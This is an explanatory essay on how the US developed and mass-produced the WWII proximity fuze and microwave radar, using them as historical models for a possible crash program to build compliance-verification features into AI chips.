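# The proximity fuze and MIT Radiation Laboratory radar as models for a crash program in AI chip verification

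## Electronics in 1940 and verification features in AI chips

The proximity fuze and microwave radar were two electronic devices that the United States developed and mass-produced during the Second World War. The fuze was a radio small and tough enough to be fired in the nose of an artillery shell, and it set off the explosive when the shell came near an aircraft. Microwave radar found aircraft, ships and surfaced submarines with radio waves about 10 centimetres long, far shorter than those of earlier sets. Section T, a group under the physicist Merle Tuve, developed the shell fuze. The Radiation Laboratory at MIT, or Rad Lab, was the main American centre for microwave radar. In the summer of 1940 no factory could supply either device. By 1945 American industry had made some 22 million fuzes. The Rad Lab's designs had led to $1.5 billion of radar production, according to its successor, MIT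 Lincoln Laboratory.

If governments agreed to limit AI development, they would have to check each other's compliance, and they might need new electronics to do it, with urgency similar to that of the wartime fuze and radar programs. One proposal is to build verification features into the chips that train AI models. Whether anyone could do that at wartime speed depends on what made the wartime programs fast.

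### What a crash program buys

A crash program is a project that uses extra money and duplicated effort to finish faster. Its engineers work in parallel on steps they would normally take in sequence. The term probably comes from the submarine's crash dive, and the US Army's radar laboratories were using it by late 1940.

A program can save time by starting one step before the previous one has finished, for example by equipping a factory while the laboratory is still changing the design. *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (1988), a study by the Congressional Budget Office, lists earlier delivery of the weapon first among the advantages of such overlap, and adds that a shorter program can also lower overhead. The risk is that a late test finds a fault and the factory has to scrap or rework what it has already made.

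A project can also save time through parallel development, which means paying several teams to solve the same problem at once because nobody knows which will succeed. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, worked out what this costs. Suppose there are N possible approaches, each with the same probability q of failing, and any one success solves the problem. The chance that at least one works is 1 − q^N. With ten approaches that each have a 20% chance of success, that comes to 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, whatever the order in which the teams try them. The order matters for time and money. A manager who tries them one by one can stop at the first success and save the cost of the rest, while a manager who starts all ten together pays for all ten. If each approach takes one period and costs one unit, Scherer's formulas give these figures:

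| Approaches tried at once | Longest possible time (periods) | Average time (periods) | Expected cost (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

The first reductions in time add little to the cost, but the last adds much more. Cutting the longest possible time from ten periods to five adds half a unit, while cutting it from two periods to one adds 3.4 units.

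The number of approaches worth funding depends on the value of success. In Scherer's model, another approach is worth funding if it costs less than the benefit of success multiplied by the chance of success it adds. On the numbers above, a result worth ten times the cost of one approach justifies four approaches, and a result worth a hundred times that cost justifies fourteen. War greatly raises the value of an early answer, so duplication that would look wasteful in peacetime can be sensible. The simplest form of the model omits the fact that teams starting on the same day learn nothing from one another's failures, which Scherer counts as a further cost of haste.

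### Vacuum tubes, radar and the near miss

Electronic devices in 1940 were built from vacuum tubes, which are sealed bulbs with the air pumped out. Inside the tube, a hot electrode called the cathode gives off electrons, and a positively charged electrode called the anode pulls them across the gap. The common type has a wire grid between the two electrodes. A small voltage on the grid controls a much larger current through the tube, so the tube can amplify a signal. If some of the output is fed back to the grid, the tube oscillates, and an antenna connected to it sends out radio waves.

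Radar uses those waves to measure distance. A transmitter sends a pulse lasting perhaps a microsecond (a millionth of a second), then stops while a receiver detects the echo. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond and have to go out and back, so each microsecond of delay corresponds to 150 metres of distance. The echo from an aircraft 15 kilometres away arrives after 100 microseconds. A cathode-ray tube, like the picture tube of an early television, displays the echo as a small peak called a "pip". The American newsreel *Radar* (1945) explained the pip to cinema audiences after the Army and Navy had lifted secrecy.

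If a radar's antenna concentrates the waves into a beam, the operator can find a target's direction by turning the antenna until the echo is strongest. As a rule of thumb, the width of a dish's beam in degrees is about 70 times the wavelength divided by the dish's diameter. At a wavelength of 1.5 metres, a beam 10 degrees wide needs an antenna more than 10 metres across, which no aircraft could carry. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, the same beam needs an antenna only 70 centimetres across.

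Britain had already run into this limit. *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada* (Redhead, 2001) reports that the British coastal radar chain worked at 10 to 13 metres and could detect aircraft flying at 15,000 feet out to about 150 miles. Britain's experimental airborne sets worked at 1.5 metres, and their beams were so broad that they also struck the ground. Beyond a certain range, the ground echo drowned out the weak echo from another aircraft. Shorter waves would solve this problem, give sharper images and allow smaller equipment, so the physicist Mark Oliphant pressed for a tube that could deliver about a kilowatt at 10 centimetres.

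Ordinary tubes could not do it because at 10 centimetres the voltage reverses every sixth of a billionth of a second, and an electron may not have crossed the gap between electrodes before the field turns against it. The tube's own wires and electrodes also store energy and oppose rapid changes of current. Designers therefore made everything smaller. The Radio Corporation of America spaced the electrodes of its "acorn" tube about five thousandths of an inch apart (Brittain, 1985, *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age*). Tubes like this reached higher frequencies but gave very little power, and a radar needs a great deal because only a tiny fraction of each pulse comes back.

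An anti-aircraft shell might take ten seconds to reach a bomber, and a bomber flying at 400 kilometres an hour moves more than a kilometre in that time. A contact fuze worked only if the shell hit the aircraft. A time fuze, which the crew set before firing, could burst the shell nearby and throw fragments over a wide area, but only if the crew had predicted the range correctly. A shell moving at 500 metres a second covers 50 metres in a tenth of a second, so a small error in the range or the timer wasted the shot. Estimates of the rounds British guns fired for each aircraft they brought down early in the Blitz range from 2,500 to 100,000.

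A proximity fuze, or VT fuze, uses radio to detect when a target is near and then bursts the shell. The crew still have to aim well, but they no longer need the exact range, the hardest quantity to predict. The difficulty was making a radio that could survive being fired from a gun. Invention & Technology's *Deadly Accuracy* puts the acceleration at up to 20,000 times gravity and the spin at up to 30,000 revolutions a minute, and adds that many scientists thought such a fuze impossible.

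### The NDRC, the OSRD and the Tizard Mission

American civilian scientists had little part in weapons research before 1940. The Army and Navy ran separate programs, and neither made much effort to involve university physicists. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, wanted a civilian body that could judge for itself what new weapons were possible and pay for the research. On 12 June 1940 he took a one-page plan to President Roosevelt, who approved it in under fifteen minutes. The Council of National Defense, a dormant body of cabinet secretaries dating from the First World War, created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) on 27 June. Creating it through the Council let Bush use the president's emergency funds without waiting for Congress. The committee contracted with universities and companies, whose scientists stayed at their own institutions,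 and spent about $6 million in its first year.

That arrangement lasted twelve months. The NDRC could pay for research, but not for the engineering needed to turn a laboratory model into something a factory could make. On 28 June 1941, *Executive Order 8807* (Roosevelt, 1941) created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) and placed the NDRC inside it. The order made the new office responsible for "creating, developing, and improving" the devices of warfare and allowed its director to contract with individuals, universities and industrial firms. Bush became director, the NDRC now recommended contracts to him, and Congress funded the office directly. Spending rose to roughly $40 million the following year.

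The NDRC had begun work on both wartime devices before any British help arrived. Tuve took charge of Section T in August 1940 to look for a proximity fuze. A Microwave Committee under Alfred Loomis, a wealthy amateur physicist with his own laboratory, surveyed short-wave radar and, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, found no microwave source strong enough for radar.

Britain had the cavity magnetron, a new kind of magnetron that the physicists John Randall and Henry Boot at Birmingham University had sketched in a single afternoon in November 1939. It was a copper block with a cathode down the middle and a ring of holes, or cavities, around it. A magnet bends the electrons into circling paths, and as they pass the mouths of the cavities they make them resonate, somewhat as breath across the neck of a bottle makes a note. The size of the cavities sets the wavelength. The device uses the electrons'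 travel time, which severely limited ordinary tubes.

The first cavity magnetron ran on 21 February 1940, with wax sealing its joints and a pump maintaining the vacuum, and produced 400 watts at 9.8 centimetres. Redhead reports that engineers at the General Electric Company's laboratories in Wembley had built sealed tubes by June. They pulsed the tubes at very high voltage and fitted a larger, oxide-coated cathode after a French visitor brought a tube showing that such cathodes could withstand such use. To drill copies quickly, they used the chamber of a Colt revolver as a guide because it was the right size. Peak power reached 5 kilowatts by 1 July and about 10 kilowatts in August.

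Others had thought of using cavities before Randall and Boot. An engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories filed a patent on a four-cavity magnetron in 1934, and Soviet and Japanese teams built working tubes before the war. Redhead adds that the Japanese had an all-metal prototype close to the British design in 1941, but lacked the magnet material and the factories to make it in quantity.

Sir Henry Tizard, a senior adviser to the British Air Ministry, proposed giving the country's military secrets to the United States and Canada in return for help with technology and production. Churchill gave final approval on 9 August 1940, and the Tizard Mission assembled in Washington in September with a black metal box of documents and the twelfth magnetron made at Wembley. Two of its members showed the magnetron to the Americans at Loomis's apartment on 19 September. On 6 October it ran at a Bell laboratory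 in New Jersey and produced 10 to 15 kilowatts. An X-ray then showed eight cavities where the British drawings had six, and the Americans suspected a trick until they learned in a telephone call to Wembley that the engineers had changed the design without updating the drawings. Bell took a contract for thirty copies and delivered the first five by 2 December to the Rad Lab, which was still being set up at MIT.

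The mission's contribution to the fuze is less clear. Richard Roberts, one of Tuve's physicists, credited the idea to England by way of the mission, according to the memoir *Richard Brooke Roberts*. But Section T already existed when the British described their work that September, and Tuve later said he had worked out the scheme before he saw their circuits. The dates support Tuve's claim to the general idea. The British did hand over a radio circuit they had tested in rockets, where the acceleration is around 100 times gravity, but the Americans had to adapt it for guns.

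### AI chips and what they might verify

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that trains and runs AI models by doing huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Operators usually install thousands of them in a data centre, joined by fast links. A verification feature is hardware or firmware (the low-level software stored in a device) in or beside the chip that lets another party check a claim about where the chip is or what it is computing. Suppose two states agreed that neither would train a model with more than a certain amount of computation. Each would want evidence from the other's data centres without revealing its own trade or military secrets. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanisms that could report the computation used in a training run, show how many accelerators work together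 in a cluster, or confirm a chip's location. It also discusses chips that run only with a valid licence, which goes beyond verification to enforcement. Some of these features may need only new firmware on existing chip designs.

Any verification feature that needs new circuits has to go through the same stages as the chip, from design to installation in a data centre. Engineers write the design as code, simulate it, and convert it into a layout of transistors and wiring. They then send the finished design to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out. The manufacturer is usually a foundry, a company that makes chips other companies have designed. O'Gara and colleagues name Nvidia as the dominant designer and the Taiwanese company TSMC as the dominant foundry. The foundry makes a set of masks, which carry the pattern of each layer, and builds up the circuits on silicon wafers over several months.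 Workers then test the chips, package them with memory, mount them in servers and install the servers. After tape-out, a firmware fault may still be easy to correct, but a fault in the circuits can mean new masks and another run through the foundry. By contrast, the Wembley engineers could go from six cavities to eight without changing the drawings.

A verification feature also has to work when the chip's owner tries to defeat it. Gunners wanted the fuze to work, but a state that meant to break an agreement would want the feature in its chips to fail unnoticed, so O'Gara and colleagues ask for protection against attackers who may have a government's resources. Success in 1945 therefore does not by itself show that a crash program would succeed for chip verification. The wartime programs had parallel teams, government contracts and factories that already made similar products. Which of these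 conditions made them fast, and which would hold for AI chips?

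## Designing a radio fuze that survives a gun

In August 1940 Captain Gilbert Hoover of the US Navy told the NDRC that the fleet needed a proximity fuze for its anti-aircraft shells. Allard's *The Development of the Radio Proximity Fuze* traces the shell fuze project to that request. Section T started work that month at the Carnegie Institution's Department of Terrestrial Magnetism in Washington, where space was so short that staff often met on the lawn. According to Carnegie Science, Tuve didn't want any "damn fool in this laboratory to save money"; he wanted people to save time.

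Henry Porter, who joined the group that summer, recalled in *Recollections on the Development of Radio-Controlled Proximity Fuzes* that the general advice was to build a fuze for rockets, which accelerate far more gently than shells, and accept a less effective weapon. The Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes* says the British had considered a shell fuze and judged the difficulties insurmountable, at least during the war. Tuve and Roberts wanted to test that judgement before accepting it.

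### The requirement and the circuit

The Navy's main anti-aircraft weapon was a 5-inch gun. Howeth (1963), in *The Proximity Fuze*, describes the space for the fuze as about the size of a pint milk bottle. That space had to hold a transmitter and receiver, a battery, a small explosive charge and the safety switches. All of them had to survive 20,000 g (20,000 times gravity) when the gun fired and a spin of about 30,000 turns a minute. At 20,000 g, a one-gram part presses on its mounting as hard as a 20-kilogram weight at rest. The spin adds an outward pull of about 10,000 g on anything one centimetre from the shell's axis, and that pull continues after the shell leaves the gun.

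The transmitter was a tube oscillator that sent out a continuous radio wave. A metal cap on the nose fed the wave to the body of the shell, so the whole shell acted as the antenna. When the wave struck an aircraft, a little of its energy came back to the same antenna. Because the shell and the aircraft were approaching each other, the Doppler effect gave the returning wave a slightly higher frequency than the outgoing one. The two waves alternately reinforced and opposed each other in the oscillator, producing a beat signal, a slow rise and fall in the current at the difference between their frequencies.

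The frequency of the beat follows from the geometry. If the shell and the aircraft approach each other at v metres a second, the wave's round trip shortens by 2v metres every second. Each time it shortens by one wavelength, the returning wave moves once in and out of step with the outgoing one. The beat frequency is therefore

f = 2v / wavelength

At 200 megahertz (200 million cycles a second), the wavelength is 1.5 metres. A closing speed of 600 metres a second gives a signal of 2 × 600 / 1.5, or 800 hertz, which is audible. An ordinary audio amplifier with just two small tubes could strengthen it.

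The amplified beat went to a thyratron, a gas-filled tube that works as a switch. It blocks current until the voltage on its grid passes a set level, and then conducts heavily. The beat grew stronger as the shell neared the aircraft, and at about 70 feet (21 metres) it was strong enough to trip the thyratron. A capacitor then discharged through an electric detonator, which set off a second detonator and finally the shell.

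A bursting shell throws most of its fragments out sideways, so distance alone was not a good enough trigger. The best moment to burst is when the aircraft lies in the path of those fragments, and the designers used the beat frequency to help find it. The National Defense Research Committee's 1946 volume on radio fuzes gives the formula as f = 2v cos α / wavelength, where α is the angle between the shell's path and the line to the target. In the example above, the beat is 800 hertz when the aircraft is dead ahead, 400 hertz when it is 60 degrees off the path, and zero when it is directly abeam. An amplifier that favoured the frequency for the chosen angle would delay the burst until the aircraft had reached about that angle. The shell's shape also helped, because an antenna of that form is most sensitive to the side and least sensitive straight ahead.

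Other radio schemes were possible. A transmitter on the ground could have lit up the aircraft with radio waves, leaving only a receiver in the shell, but each gun site would then have needed extra equipment. A fuze could also have timed pulses as a radar does, but that would have required more circuitry. The same volume explains that the engineers who built fuzes for bombs and rockets chose the simpler Doppler type because they expected a complicated fuze to be too large and too slow to manufacture.

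The fuze required no new physics, and Tuve himself wrote that the ideas were "simple and well known everywhere". *APL and the VT Fuze*, a history from the Applied Physics Laboratory, reports his view that success depended on a great number of empirical factors, each tied to the design of a particular component. The British case supports him, since the British already had a working circuit but no tubes suitable for a shell fired from a gun. If Tuve was right, the difficulty was finding out which filament, weld or piece of glass would fail, and theory could answer only part of that. Progress depended heavily on how many parts the group could build, break and examine in a week, which extra money and people can increase.

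### Making the parts strong enough

One afternoon in 1940 Tuve asked Roberts whether a glass radio tube could withstand 22,000 g. That evening Roberts tested an old type 38 tube at 8,000 g, and it survived. The next morning an acorn tube survived 20,000 g. According to *Richard Brooke Roberts*, it was attached to a lead sphere dropped from the top of the cyclotron building.

A fall can produce such a force because the average deceleration, in multiples of gravity, equals the height of the fall divided by the stopping distance. An object that drops 10 metres and stops within half a millimetre undergoes 20,000 g. But that stop lasts less than a ten-thousandth of a second, while a gun pushes its shell for several thousandths, so the drop was only a first screening.

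Section T then tried small hearing-aid tubes already on the market. Late in 1940 its staff mounted them in blocks and dropped them on concrete and armour plate. The tubes were very strong in some directions, and one withstood more than 20,000 g in a centrifuge lent by Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia. The manufacturers Raytheon and Hytron then supplied small batches with reinforced parts. Porter recalled that the tubes became more rugged as they became smaller, which is expected because shrinking a part reduces its weight faster than its strength.

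Theory did help with the metal structure inside the tube. Raymond Mindlin, a stress engineer at Columbia University, had just been working out why the Tacoma Narrows Bridge failed. He brought graphs and a method for calculating how much acceleration a tube's grid could withstand, given its shape and material. Porter thought this largely solved the structural problem. The glass took longer. Section T embedded the tubes in wax to protect them, and RCA began developing metal-cased tubes as a fallback if glass never proved strong enough. Better glass and mountings eventually made the metal tube unnecessary, and work on it stopped.

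A tube had to perform well electrically as well as survive firing. A Canadian firm brought in a tube designed for 75,000 g, and Section T could not damage it in the centrifuge or a gun, but its electrical performance was poor. Tubes also had to produce little noise when shaken. If a tube's electrodes vibrate, the current through it varies, which is called microphonic noise. The beat signal's low frequency had made the circuit simple, but some of this noise fell in the same audio range. The amplifier strengthened both, so a rattling tube could set off the shell.

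To test parts under real conditions, the group made a smooth-bore gun from gas pipe and set it up in a farmyard in Virginia. They fired homemade projectiles straight up, found the holes where they landed, and dug the projectiles out with posthole diggers. The engineers could then open each projectile and see which part had broken. A small copper ball under a steel cylinder recorded the force of firing, since a greater force flattened the ball more. An Army 37-millimetre gun later replaced the gas pipe.

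Around the end of April 1941, ground receivers picked up an oscillator's signal throughout its flight from the 37-millimetre gun. Porter remembered that one oscillator survived the landing and kept transmitting from the ground. By June the group had a circuit that was sensitive enough and small enough for a fuze.

The first design fit only the Navy's 5-inch shell because the only suitable battery, a dry battery, was two inches across. A narrower version existed, but it lasted only two or three months in storage. The National Carbon Company therefore developed a battery that stayed inactive until the gun fired. The shock of firing broke a glass capsule of liquid inside the battery, and the shell's spin forced the liquid between the plates. This battery was ready for trials in February 1942, though the first production fuzes still used dry cells.

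The fuze also had to be safe for the gun crew. When the gun fired, the shock closed switches that connected the battery, and an electrical delay kept the detonator from firing until the tubes had warmed up and the first vibrations had died down. Section T also wanted a mechanical clock to prevent a burst in the first 0.3 to 0.5 seconds of flight. It had no satisfactory clock until mid-1942, so all the early tests relied on the electrical delay alone. Section T's safety standard was no more than one burst near the muzzle in a million rounds.

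### Photoelectric, acoustic and radio sensing

In the autumn of 1940 nobody knew whether the radio tubes would ever be good enough, so Section T worked on several kinds of fuze at once. Roberts led the work on a radio fuze and Lawrence Hafstad led the work on a photoelectric one, while others studied a fuze triggered by sound. Section T also made smaller efforts on electrostatic sensing and on a fuze that an operator would set off from the ground.

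The photoelectric fuze looked like the easy option. Sharpe's *Optical and Magnetic Proximity Fuzes* describes a later rocket version with a clear plastic nose and a ring-shaped lens, which gathered light from all around and focused it on a photocell. When an aircraft entered the lens's narrow field of view, the light changed suddenly, and the photocell turned the change into an electrical pulse. An amplifier then strengthened the pulse enough to trip a thyratron. The fuze needed no transmitter, but without an added light source it worked only by day.

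By early 1941 Section T had almost finished a photoelectric fuze for shells. Howeth reports that the photocells then failed under the centrifugal force of the shell's spin. The group had also found acoustic, electrostatic, thermal and magnetic methods unsatisfactory. That spring it abandoned every method except radio for its shell fuze.

The National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, had joined the project in November 1940 and at first worked on much the same range of devices. In July 1941 the NDRC's fuze work was split by type of weapon. Section T kept the fuzes for shells that spin in flight, and the Bureau took those for non-spinning weapons, first bombs and rockets and later mortar shells. The Bureau's work came under another NDRC group, Section E, headed by Alexander Ellett.

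The division made sense because the two kinds of fuze worked on the same principle but shared little hardware. A shell's spin could activate a battery or a safety switch, but a bomb had no such spin. A bomb fuze could instead take its power from a small windmill in the airstream, but it had to work at −40 degrees after a long flight at high altitude. The forces differed even more. The Bureau's test rockets accelerated at about 500 g, a fortieth of the acceleration in a gun.

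Hafstad's photoelectric project moved to the Bureau as well, and the Army put most of its early effort and money into it. In 1942 Bell Telephone Laboratories took on designing a version for the Army's 4.5-inch rocket, which did not spin and required the fuze to withstand only 1,000 g. Western Electric manufactured it in large quantities. The National Defense Research Committee's *Summary, Photoelectric Fuzes and Miscellaneous Projects* (1946) explains that the project's backers had expected a photoelectric fuze to reach production sooner than a radio one. The radio fuze for rockets reached production just as soon, and it worked at night. The Army still wanted a reserve of a second type for emergencies, but the project ended in October 1943 without going beyond its first model.

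The photoelectric fuze was a reasonable backup in 1940 in case the radio tubes failed, and nobody could have known then that it would not be needed. But the experts misjudged which approach would be quickest. If the NDRC had backed only the apparent favourite, it would have had a rocket fuze that worked only in daylight and nothing for the Navy's guns.

### The Bureau of Standards program

The Bureau's radio team under Harry Diamond had its basic circuit working early. According to *Radio Proximity Fuzes*, an account from NIST, the Bureau's successor, the team's transmitters used 75 to 110 megahertz, lower than the example above, and produced beats of a few hundred hertz. In May 1941 an aircraft dropped six fuzed practice bombs from 3,000 feet, and the fuzes worked close to the calculated heights above the ground.

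Reliability came more slowly. Diamond (1942), in *Radio Proximity Fuzes for Bombs and Rockets*, reports 75 bomb drops between January and April 1942. Fifty fuzes worked, ten went off early and fifteen did not go off. The success rate fell from 80% for drops from 5,000 feet to 60% from 10,000 feet. Diamond blamed mainly vibration in the flimsy tails of the practice bombs. Of some 50 rocket fuzes, over 90% survived the launch, but only a little more than half worked near the ground. On 27 May the team fired 17 rockets at crossed antennas hung from a balloon. Nine fuzes went off at the target, one went off as soon as it armed, and four did not go off. The other three went off early, and Diamond suspected that a row of trees had triggered them.

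Secrecy made the engineering harder. If the enemy recovered an unexploded bomb, its tubes might help them build a fuze for shells, so the military required the tubes in bomb and rocket fuzes to break at between 10,000 and 20,000 g. A tube built to be free of vibration noise also tends to be strong, and the designers had to reject some good tubes because they would not break. The rule lasted until the autumn of 1944.

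Overlapping design and production also caused problems in the Bureau's program. Manufacturers often tooled up before a design was complete, and from then on the amount of retooling a change required limited what the designers could alter. The T-5, a fuze for the 4.5-inch rocket, was under development before the rocket itself was finished, so its designers had to assume a pattern for the fragments, and the pattern they assumed was wrong. A later analysis considered a single rocket fired from 1,000 yards behind a twin-engined bomber that could not get home on one engine. The rocket had a 1 in 10 chance of preventing the bomber's return, and delaying the burst by about 50 feet of flight would have raised that to 1 in 4.

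Priorities also changed faster than engineers could develop fuzes. The T-50 bomb fuze had an antenna suited to attacks on aircraft, but by the time it was ready, the Allies controlled the air and wanted bombs that burst just above the ground. The Bureau adapted the T-50 for this use. The T-51 had a better antenna for it, but had started with a lower priority and arrived later.

The National Defense Research Committee's figures for the main radio types add up to roughly 1.3 million bomb and rocket fuzes. About 85% worked as required in tests over the whole production program, as did 91% to 94% of the types still in production when the war ended. Yet the forces used only about 20,000 in action, mostly in bombs, because the fuzes reached them late. Factories were still tooling up to make mortar fuzes when the war ended.

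### Test firings of the shell fuze, 1941 to 1942

Section T had fired its circuits from 5-inch guns at the Navy's proving ground at Dahlgren, Virginia, since the summer of 1941. Porter described one trial of ten fuzes in which some did nothing, some transmitted but failed to burst, and a few exploded early. Finally one burst as it approached the water, which he took as proof that the idea was feasible.

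By September a complete fuze had survived a whole flight and worked at the end of it. But the trials of complete fuzes that began at Dahlgren that month went badly, because many burst too soon. The engineers found broken parts, unsteady battery voltages and microphonic noise. The oscillator tube had two filaments, whose vibrations beat against each other at a frequency inside the amplifier's range, and this probably caused many of the early bursts. The designers switched to a tube with a single filament and reshaped the amplifier's response to reduce the remaining noise.

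In September 1941 Tuve also demanded "constant and unsolicited" advice from experienced officers, arguing that civilians could not foresee every military requirement. Commander William Parsons became the main link with the Navy. Allard attributes much of the good relationship that followed to Parsons's knowledge of both engineering and naval tactics.

On 29 January 1942 the Navy test-fired fuzes made on a small pilot line, using standard shells and a standard 5-inch gun. The shells flew five miles and came down over water, which reflects radio waves well. Fifty-two percent burst as they neared the surface. The Navy accepted that result and told the Crosley Corporation, a radio manufacturer, to begin pilot production. A fuze that failed almost half the time would have been a poor product in peacetime, but the alternative was time-fuzed shells that mostly burst in the wrong place.

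The water test showed that the fuze could survive the gun and detect a reflection, but not where the shell would burst around an aircraft, which is a much smaller and more complicated target. Some critics doubted that the fragments would hit anything. The University of Michigan studied the problem with small models, and in April 1942 Section T hung a full-size aircraft from a balloon at Parris Island and fired 5-inch shells past it. The fuzes responded, but the bursts appeared slightly behind the target. The test shells contained black powder, which delayed the visible burst. The engineers measured this delay, and it seemed to account for the error.

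With the safety clock finished, a second firing over water reached a 70% success rate. The Navy then arranged a trial at sea. On 12 August 1942 the new cruiser USS Cleveland fired at radio-controlled aircraft over Chesapeake Bay. Only about a tenth of the crew had experience, and the controllers put the drones through every evasive manoeuvre they could. The Navy had set aside two days, but Howeth, who was aboard, records that four bursts destroyed all three available drones early on the first day. Porter remembered the firing continuing into a second morning, with another drone lost at launch and fewer than a dozen fuzes used. Both men say three drones were shot down, and four effective bursts are compatible with fewer than a dozen rounds fired.

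The sample was only three drones, and they did not fire back, but this was the first time a ship's crew had used the fuze against moving aircraft. The Navy was unwilling to wait for more data, and Crosley started full-scale production in September.

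## Producing 22 million fuzes

The Navy started buying fuzes before it had one that worked reliably. In late October 1941, while many of the test fuzes at Dahlgren were still bursting too soon, the Bureau of Ordnance, which bought the fleet's guns and ammunition, told Crosley to expect a secret project of the highest priority. According to Ed Jennings's article on the naval weapons website NavWeaps, a letter of intent followed in late November and a contract for 500 fuzes in December. Pilot production followed the water test of 29 January 1942. *APL and the VT Fuze* dates the production contract to January, but *VT Fuzes*, a chapter of the Bureau's official history by Rowland and Boyd (1953), dates it to February.

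The Bureau paid for factories as well as fuzes. According to *VT Fuzes*, it had committed over $50 million before anyone fired a fuze at a real target, which first happened in April 1942. It was also willing to accept fuzes that worked only half the time, when its standards were five times lower than normal for ordnance. This presumably means that it allowed about five times as many failures as usual, since ordinary time fuzes worked 90% to 95% of the time. Commander Parsons gave Porter an estimate of the losses from waiting: a battleship every three months, a cruiser every month and 150 lives a day.

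It is less clear who placed the first large order. The first production orders date from Admiral William Blandy's time as head of the Bureau, because Crosley started work in 1942 and, by Allard's account, Admiral G. F. Hussey replaced Blandy in 1943. Yet Allard also writes that Hussey "went out on a limb" for a first production contract worth $85 million. The Bureau's fuze contracts for all of 1942 came to $60 million, so if the $85 million figure is right, it was probably for a later order, from 1943 or after.

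By then Section T had outgrown the Carnegie Institution. In March 1942 the OSRD took direct control of the section and contracted with Johns Hopkins University to run it. The university leased a garage in Silver Spring, Maryland, and Tuve named the new organisation the Applied Physics Laboratory. Its staff grew from 100 in 1942 to 700 in 1944.

Companies manufactured the fuzes, but the laboratory remained responsible for the design, which kept changing after production had started. Companies that held both a Navy production contract and an OSRD development contract had to keep a small pilot line running beside the main assembly line. OSRD supervisors often advised company engineers, and *VT Fuzes* records frequent friction between the two groups. They eventually agreed that OSRD staff would handle research, testing and quality control, company engineers would run the assembly lines, and the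 Bureau would approve each design change.

### The tube manufacturers

In September 1944 Tuve wrote to an Army officer about the companies that Section T had started on rugged tubes between 1940 and 1942. He did not name them. All five of their designs survived gunfire and worked in fuzes, but only one company could make enough tubes. *APL and the VT Fuze* quotes his account, which comes to this:

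| Company | Highest output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Laboratory quantities | Spent large sums on pilot lines for two years and never reached factory production |
| B | 4,000 a day | Made tubes continuously from early 1941, but the fuze makers used them only as occasional substitutes |
| C | 20,000 a day | Had fairly good tubes in 1940, but the design did not suit fast production, which ended in early 1944 |
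| D | 260,000 a day | Main supplier in September 1944 |
| E | 2 million in total | Poor electrical characteristics made the fuzes variable, so the program set the tubes aside and production stopped in early 1943 |

A sixth company built a factory but switched it to other work at Section T's request. Company D was evidently Sylvania, because *VT Fuzes* names Sylvania as the only one of five tube makers that could make good tubes in the quantities the Navy needed.

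Each fuze contained five tubes, so Company B at its best could supply enough tubes for 800 fuzes a day, and Company C could supply enough for 4,000. Sylvania's 260,000 tubes were enough for 52,000 fuzes.

A tube design could pass a gun test and still be impossible to manufacture quickly. Suppose welding a filament in place takes a skilled technician ten minutes. That hardly matters for a few hundred prototypes, but at 400,000 tubes a day, a rate Sylvania later exceeded, the weld would occupy more than 8,000 people working eight-hour shifts. If a different design let a new worker do it in 30 seconds, about 400 people would be enough. Most of the workers on these lines were women in their first factory job, so a design that relied on a laboratory technician's skill was a poor choice even if the tube survived firing.

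Changing a tube to make it easier to build could weaken it. Porter recalled that a series of fuzes malfunctioned after a manufacturer enlarged the welding tabs on the filaments so that workers could see them better. He doesn't explain why, but a larger tab is heavier, and at 20,000 g a little extra weight pulls hard on a fine wire. Brittle glass caused another run of failures. The engineers could usually recognise and correct such faults, but each correction required another round of test firing.

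The tubes also had to be consistent, because one bad tube made a fuze fail, which is why Company E's two million tubes were of so little use. If each tube works with probability r, and the tubes fail independently, all five tubes in a fuze work with probability r^5. When 95% of tubes are good, only 77% of fuzes have five good ones. When 87% are good, the figure drops to 50%, and tube failures alone account for the Bureau's whole allowance for failure, leaving no room for failures of the battery or the detonator.

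Sylvania joined the program in the autumn of 1941, about a year after Raytheon and Hytron. Porter remembered that Roger Wise, a Sylvania engineer, added a third requirement for the tube. Besides having the right electrical characteristics and surviving the gun, it had to "be producible in enormous quantities". That probably helped, but one success among several companies is weak evidence that it did. Tuve wrote that some design factors "unpredictably limit production". If he was right, nobody could have predicted in 1940 which company would succeed by examining the tubes, and paying several companies protected the Navy against failure in the factory as well as in the laboratory.

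The Navy cancelled the other companies' tube contracts during 1943 and 1944 and then depended on Sylvania alone. Sylvania spread the work over 23 plants and by the end of the war was making nearly half a million tubes a day, compared with 600,000 a day for the entire American tube industry in peacetime. Its price fell from $5.50 a tube to less than 40 cents. Howeth, who drew on the Bureau's history, gives the first price as $5.05, which looks like a copying error.

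### Output and cost

Crosley, Sylvania, RCA, Eastman Kodak and McQuay-Norris assembled the fuzes. Assembly began in September 1942, and output averaged 500 a day in October. It rose to more than 40,000 a day by the end of 1944 and about 70,000 in the last months of the war. More than 2,000 suppliers served the five assembly plants. National Carbon, Eastman Kodak and the Hoover Company together made about 100,000 batteries a day. National Carbon had a large battery plant in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, built for the program.

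Crosley made 5,205,913 fuzes, 24% of the total. In a post-war interview that Jennings cites, Lewis Crosley said the company made 16,500 a day, with 10,000 employees working around the clock, seven days a week.

*APL and the VT Fuze* gives output up to December 1943, output for 1944, and a total of 22,073,481 fuzes up to 14 August 1945. The 1945 figure is that total minus the first two. The contract values come from *VT Fuzes*.

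| Period | Fuzes made | Contracts ($ million) | Contract value per fuze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 and 1943 | 1,290,000 | 260 | $202 |
| 1944 | 8,301,000 | 300 | $36 |
| 1 January to 14 August 1945 | 12,482,481 | 450 | $36 |
| Total | 22,073,481 | 1,010 | $46 |

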